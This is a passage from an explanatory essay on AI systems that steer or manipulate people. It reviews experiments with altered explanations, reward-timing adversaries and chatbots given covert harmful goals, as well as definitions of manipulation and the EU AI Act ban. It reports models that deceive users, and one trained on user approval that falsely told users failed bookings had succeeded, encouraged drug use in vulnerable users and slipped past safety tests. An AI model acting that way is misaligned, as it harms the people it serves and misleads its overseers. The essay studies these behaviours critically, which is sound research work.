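The altered explanations in Li and Yin's experiment were scores that supposedly showed how much each feature of a case had pushed the AI toward its prediction. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

To learn how people use such scores, Li and Yin first recorded 272 people making 15 decisions each. Some saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. Others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly removed or exaggerated some scores, which gave the data some of the variety that an adversary needs. Li and Yin then trained a two-layer neural network to predict each decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. Its accuracy on held-out data was 65% to 79%, depending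 on the task.

Li and Yin then used this network as a surrogate. They started with random scores and changed them in small steps, each making the surrogate more likely to choose the target decision. A penalty discouraged scores that added up to the opposite of the AI's prediction. The method needs no access to the AI model. It doesn't need reinforcement learning either, because it treats each case separately and ignores how one explanation might affect a person's trust in the next.

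The hostile version was meant to make people's decisions unfair. For example, the explanations pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Li and Yin measured unfairness by how much people's rates of false positives and false negatives differed between the groups. They compared 310 people who saw altered explanations with about 600 who saw ordinary ones.

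The gap in false positives grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), and the gap in false negatives grew significantly in the bias task (p < 0.01). The toxicity task showed only a marginal effect. Three of the eight combinations of task and measure were therefore significant. If the eight were independent, chance would produce three or more significant results less than 1% of the time, so the influence is probably real. But it is less consistent than the paper suggests when it says that explanations "easily" influence people. Li and Yin give the effect sizes only in charts.

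The researchers also write that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. They inferred this from ratings of the explanations' usefulness, transparency and similar qualities, which were mostly about the same for altered and ordinary explanations, and didn't count how many people noticed. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so even someone who found the scores odd had nothing to compare them with. But in the toxicity task, people reported less trust in the AI with altered explanations than with LIME's (p < 0.01). The altered scores may have gone unnoticed in the other tasks because LIME's are often confusing too. In the income and reoffending tasks, LIME's scores added up to something only loosely related to the AI's prediction.

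The benign version steered people toward the decision favored by a statistical combination of human judgment and the AI's prediction, which was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations significantly improved people's accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people already got more than 80% right. As with MAX and FAIR in the trust task, only the goal had to change. The evidence for the benign version is somewhat weaker because Li and Yin recruited those 276 people separately instead of randomly assigning them alongside the others.

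A fitted model of the person can therefore guide an adversary that controls only information. Li and Yin's hostile condition is the better evidence for this because it used random assignment and kept the AI's predictions the same. *Learning to Lie* also examines the problem of preserving trust over many rounds, but its comparison is much weaker. Neither experiment included a simple hand-written method with the same goal, so they don't show whether the fitted model was necessary.

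In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested misleading explanations written without a learned model of human choice. They had a language model explain right and wrong answers in various styles and asked 205 people how much they trusted each answer on a seven-point scale. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The near-equal ratings among people who relied on the explanation probably exaggerate how well the explanations worked, since people who could see that an answer was wrong would tend to cite their own knowledge instead. The most persuasive explanations combined a neutral tone with citations and statistics, and a designer could have guessed that without fitting a model to human choices.

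## When steering is manipulation, and what the experiments show about AI

The adviser that lied to trivia players seems an obvious case of manipulation. It is harder to classify a program that gives out real rewards at carefully chosen times, or a trustee that repays generously so that both players earn the same amount. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four conditions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Influence can meet some of these conditions without the others, and definitions of manipulation differ mainly in which ones they require.

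### Four conditions, five cases

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so improves its score. To check for this incentive, a researcher can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to the score. If a path to the score runs through a person's choices or beliefs, the incentive exists. In the two-option task, every path runs through the person's choices, because the adversary scores only when the person picks the target. A system may still fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it never learned how during training.

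Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will serve some objective, which doesn't require it to have a mind. One test they discuss is whether the system would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The two-option adversary passes in the sense that it learned different tactics when trained against simulated Q-learners instead of the human surrogate.

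*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* means they end up worse off than if the system had not acted, so measuring it requires deciding what would have happened otherwise.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option adversary | Yes | Yes | High | Almost none |
| FAIR trustee | Yes | Yes | Goal hidden, repayments visible | Depends on the comparison |
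| Cooking partner | Yes | Yes | Goal hidden, moves visible | None in points |
| RaCaS | Its designers' only | Its designers' only | High | A few cents at most |
| Lying adviser | Yes | Yes | High | Lost points |

Only the lying adviser clearly meets all four conditions, since it planned its hidden lies to hurt the team.

RaCaS, the hand-written program, does not track its success or plan ahead. If people stopped responding to regular patterns of reward, it would keep offering them until somebody rewrote it. But it influenced people as much as the trained adversary did, and participants could not have known which of the two they were facing. A definition based on incentive and intent inside the system would therefore treat the two programs differently even though they had the same effect on people. Carroll and colleagues focus on incentive and intent because they are mainly concerned with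 systems that manipulate people without anybody having planned it. In all five cases here, however, researchers chose the goal.

The FAIR trustee and the cooking partner raise the question of what has to be hidden for steering to count as manipulation. People saw every repayment and every plate on the counter, but they didn't know the program's objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, which could cover both programs. It would also cover much ordinary bargaining, where people rarely announce what they want. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance matter. They suggest that someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. On that view, the cook who left a plate within reach was doing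 something different from the cook who stood in front of the onions, though the same method trained agents for both kinds of move.

Whether FAIR harmed anybody depends on the comparison. People did better with it than if they had never invested, but slightly worse than with a trustee that repaid at random. Carroll and colleagues expect choosing a comparison to be much harder outside the laboratory, where people's views and habits change all the time without AI, often for the better.

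### Where the definitions part

Carroll and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This definition doesn't mention harm, so the two-option adversary could qualify even though it left people almost no worse off. A definition that requires people to end up worse off would exclude it. The broadest proposals count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a program that orders math exercises so that students learn more. Such a program has to influence students to be useful, and students can agree to it.

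In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm in how a system influences people from harm in what happens to them afterwards. They regard manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, so they consider this way of influencing people always harmful, even when it fails or the person benefits.

The two-option adversary is an awkward fit for definitions of manipulation built around biases and vulnerabilities. A trained adversary could steer even a simulated Q-learner, which has no emotions and none of the blind spots in reasoning that a con artist would look for, by controlling which rewards it found. Similarly, a person who concludes from 20 fruitless tries that an option is poor has reasoned quite well from rigged evidence. Such definitions could miss this kind of steering, although it is the main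 thing an adversary with control over feedback can do.

Rules about honesty could also miss this kind of steering. Every smiley face in the task accurately showed that the chosen square held a reward. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example from conversation, in which someone tries to keep a friend from flying by talking about real, recent plane crashes.

Reporting the four conditions separately seems more useful than settling on one definition. An engineer who wants to prevent manipulation should start with incentives, because changing what a system is rewarded for can stop the behavior from developing. The person being influenced has more reason to care about covertness, since people can't refuse influence they don't know about. European Union lawmakers have focused mostly on harm.

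### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, starting with manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
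- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the examples of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data (citing Carroll and colleagues) and one that learns to game human feedback. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions.

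The significant-harm condition would exclude all five cases from the ban. The Commission considers even bruises too minor to count, and the largest average loss in any of the trust games was about 55 cents. RaCaS might not even qualify as an AI system, since people wrote all of its rules. But the same techniques could fall under the ban if they risked more serious harm, for instance if the lying adviser answered medical questions.

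One of the Commission's examples looks a lot like the two-option adversary. In that example, a game analyzes how each child plays and times unpredictable rewards to keep that child playing compulsively. The Commission discusses it under a related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

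The harm condition may not cover small losses spread across many people. The Commission lists the number of people affected as one factor in judging harm, but also writes that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. A system that steered ten million people into losing 55 cents each would take $5.5 million and might still fall outside the ban. Other laws could apply, since EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm and the Digital Services Act prohibits deceptive interface designs on online platforms.

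The wording of the manipulation ban has not changed since the Act passed, though in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

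It is uncertain how courts will read the manipulation clause. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. National authorities enforce the ban. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and that it counts harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" covered by the new rules. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the first test of those rules concerned incidents at AI labs rather than manipulation.

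### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments matter for AI policy only if something similar could happen outside the laboratory. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. A model can predict how people learn well enough to be useful for steering them.
2. An agent optimized against those predictions moves real people.
3. The effect carries over to richer settings with higher stakes.
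4. Deployed systems have the data, the control and the incentive to do the same.

There is good evidence that learned models can predict people's choices in short laboratory tasks. The surrogate for the two-option task made enough errors to overstate the adversary's effect by six points, but the adversary still had a large effect on people. Nobody has shown that a model can predict how a person's habits will develop over months. The argument could hold without this premise about prediction, though, because RaCaS needed no fitted model. Showing that surrogates are poor models of people would therefore not show that people are hard to steer.

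The second premise has the most direct support. Dezfouli and colleagues influenced people's behavior in three quite different tasks. Li and Yin also influenced people, using random assignment, by altering the explanations that came with an AI system's predictions. It is uncertain how much the optimization contributed, since a good fixed list of rewards achieved most of the trained adversary's effect.

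The third premise is much weaker for agents trained this way. Researchers tested the cooking agents and the lying adviser on small groups, and the system that urged people to flee wildfires barely did better than an untrained language model. The studies with larger samples and more realistic choices used chatbots that nobody had trained against a model of the user.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

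In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with a chatbot. Some decisions were about money, such as which product to buy, and others were about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral chatbot tried to help, while a manipulative one had instructions to promote a harmful option covertly.

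With the manipulative chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral chatbot, they switched in 13% of the emotional cases. The financial figure for the neutral chatbot is 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract, so the difference in financial cases was between 26 and 33 percentage points.

Part of that difference probably comes from not having a good adviser, as in the trivia game. The neutral chatbot got people to switch to the best option in 32% of the financial cases, and some of them might otherwise have ended up with a harmful one. A third group that made the decisions without a chatbot would have separated the harm done by the bad advice from the benefit of the good advice.

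Another version of the manipulative chatbot had a list of established psychological tactics to draw on. It did no better, at about 60% and 42%, so the hidden goal was enough to steer people without the list.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants learned about a public policy, two investment funds or two dietary supplements, either by chatting with the model or turning over information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every chat, and the cards also favored one side, so the study compared two kinds of slanted information. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone.

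On policy and investments, the chats changed more minds than the cards did. They also made people more willing to sign a petition and to stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had just made. The health results were mixed. The model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned toward, and neither kind of chat significantly changed what people were willing to do.

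In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two conditions changed people's minds about equally, so counting cues is a poor way for an auditor to measure a model's influence. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so one country's average may be of little use for predicting another's.

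Chatbots may persuade better than people in some formats. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with chatbots moved opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and viewers couldn't ask questions, so the difference in format could explain the gap.

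These results partly support the third premise. AI systems can change what people say they believe and, less reliably, what they do, in settings far more complex than a choice between two squares on a screen. However, the stakes were imaginary or worth a few dollars. Because instructions alone produced these effects, the experiments add nothing to the case for surrogates.

### Training on users' approval

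Deployed systems have much of what the fourth premise requires. Recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a video site or social network, collect more records of behavior than any psychologist could. They also control much of the feedback users get there. Carroll and colleagues note that several large platforms have considered training such systems to maximize long-term measures of engagement. This would give a system an incentive to change users over many steps, which a system that optimizes only the next click lacks. It is much harder to establish whether any platform's system has learned to do this, because outsiders can't examine the systems and companies have little reason to publish evidence against themselves.

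Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the incentive in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones. They never told it to manipulate anyone.

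Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When the ticket-booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the failure. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted to hear that their plans were fine.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users respond well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. A company that read a random sample of 100 such conversations would expect to find two bad ones. The usual tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial change.

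Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users serve as a surrogate that was not fitted to records of real people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training will exploit approval of harmful replies wherever it exists, but it doesn't show how often real people approve of such replies. Targeting vulnerable users was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers gave the model descriptions implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A model wouldn't have such descriptions of real users,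 though a long history of conversations might reveal the same traits.

### Objections and replies

Each choice in the two-option experiment had a cent at stake, which makes it about as trivial as many of the choices that companies want to influence, such as which video to watch next or whether to open an app. The result is weaker evidence about large decisions, since people who stand to lose their savings will presumably think harder. Evidence about large decisions will probably stay thin because researchers can't ethically do participants serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues give this ethical limit as a reason for measuring only small losses.

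The sessions were also short, and nobody has run the experiment for long enough to know whether more time would help the participants or the adversary. Over months, people would have more chances to discover that the neglected option is better than it looks, but an adversary would also have more data about each of them.

The adversary's control over the rewards is a more serious limitation. In the two-option task, everything people knew about the squares came through the adversary. Outside the laboratory they can ask a friend, and even a modest amount of independent evidence can undo much of the steering. In the earlier worked example, a person finds rewards on 29% of their target choices and 11% of the others. Suppose a friend has tried each option 20 times under random rewards and found five rewards on each. If the person pools the friend's results with their own, the rates become 28% and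 18%, and the gap between the options shrinks from 18 points to 10.

But the adversary was also severely constrained, because the reward budget forced it to assign equal reward to both options, a rule companies don't have to follow. And within a single app, users may have little independent evidence about what they aren't being shown.

Research on nudges gives another reason for caution. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a different default. A review of several hundred results put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same results in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average, and correcting for this brought it down to 0.04. Using only the most precise result from each study gave 0.11. If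 decades of work on influencing people's choices produced such small effects, trained adversaries may also have less effect than expected.

Maier and colleagues' result is less conclusive than their title suggests. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fit no effect and some effect about equally well. The results also varied so much that some nudges probably work even if the average one does not. Szaszi and others reached a similar conclusion in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022).

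*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes 126 trials run by two nudge units, covering 23 million people. Researchers obtained the complete record of these trials, which avoids the problem of selective publication. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point effect is small but reliable, and across a million people it would change 14,000 decisions.

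Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation for RaCaS's result, which came from an open competition with random assignment and public data. Unlike a typical nudge, the program responded to each person a hundred times in a row. But the nudge research does show that a small push tends to achieve little when people have other reasons for what they do. People had no such reasons in the two-option task, so the 20-point effect is a poor guide to what the same method would achieve elsewhere.

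Finally, a customer who has a bad experience can go to a competitor, whereas a participant stays to the end because the researchers are paying. Being able to leave protects people only if they notice they are being steered. In the study of imaginary decisions, 87% of the people who discussed money with the manipulative chatbot rated it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. In the trust task, people could in effect have left by keeping their money, but on average they continued to invest with the trustee that was exploiting them. Steering can also influence the decision to leave, as in the Commission's example of the children's game.

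### One conversation and a long series

The chatbot studies and the two-option experiment measure different kinds of influence. A persuasive conversation gives someone reasons or feelings that change their mind. An adversary that steers learning controls a series of experiences from which people draw their own conclusions. No single experience has to be persuasive, or even misleading, and people may trust the conclusion more because they reached it themselves.

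The defenses also differ. Someone can check the claims in one conversation against other sources. But checking each step of a long series may reveal nothing, because the problem lies in the order of the steps and in what the person didn't get to see.

Almost all the evidence about chatbots concerns single conversations. In the study of imaginary decisions, people seemed somewhat more likely to follow bad emotional advice in later scenarios, but each person saw only three and the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.06). *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) gave each of its 120 participants twelve tasks, which is closer to a history with a chatbot, though still brief. Jones and colleagues came closer to studying learning. In their work, people who got feedback learned over several conversations whether to trust an AI adviser. But that result compares an adviser that was always right with one that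 was always wrong, so it doesn't show how people would cope with an adviser that timed its mistakes to keep their trust.

An experiment could combine the two kinds of evidence by borrowing the idea of the reward budget. Volunteers would use a shopping or news assistant for several weeks, and all of them would get the same set of true messages. An adversary would choose the order of the messages for half the volunteers, and the order would be random for the rest. Any difference between the groups' later preferences would be due to timing, as in the two-option task, and a follow-up a month later would show whether it lasted. If the difference were negligible, there would be much less reason to worry about learned steering in particular, and single conversations would deserve most of the attention.

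### Teaching, health and fair bargaining

The same methods could do a lot of good. A teacher also controls the order of someone's experiences to change what they learn, and a program that predicted which exercise would help a student most would be using the two-option adversary's method for a better goal. Li and Yin's benign explanations and Callaway and colleagues' computed nudges both helped people make better decisions.

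The Commission's guidelines allow some uses of subliminal techniques. A program that uses them to teach a foreign language is not manipulative, in the Commission's view, if it works transparently and people freely agree to it. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot that uses them to help people quit smoking, because the temporary discomfort it may cause is not significant harm.

Designers can test for manipulation by asking whether the influence would still work if people understood it. A student who learns that a program has arranged the exercises to teach fractions faster has no reason to resist, but a participant who learned that the left square's rewards were timed to create a false impression could avoid the influence by flipping a coin to choose. This test isn't sufficient, because some influence works even on people who know about it and wish it didn't. The AI Act covers techniques that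 people notice but can't resist, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also cautions against defining manipulation only as covert influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a site next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed.

In the trust task, telling people FAIR's goal might have worked better than steering them. FAIR had to steer people toward investing because they didn't know it was trained to equalize the two players' earnings. If they had known and believed this, their best strategy would have been to invest everything. The two players would then have made 600 units between them, or 300 each, compared with the roughly 240 that people earned without being told. But the designer of the exploitative trustee could make the same claim, so investors would need some way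 to check it.
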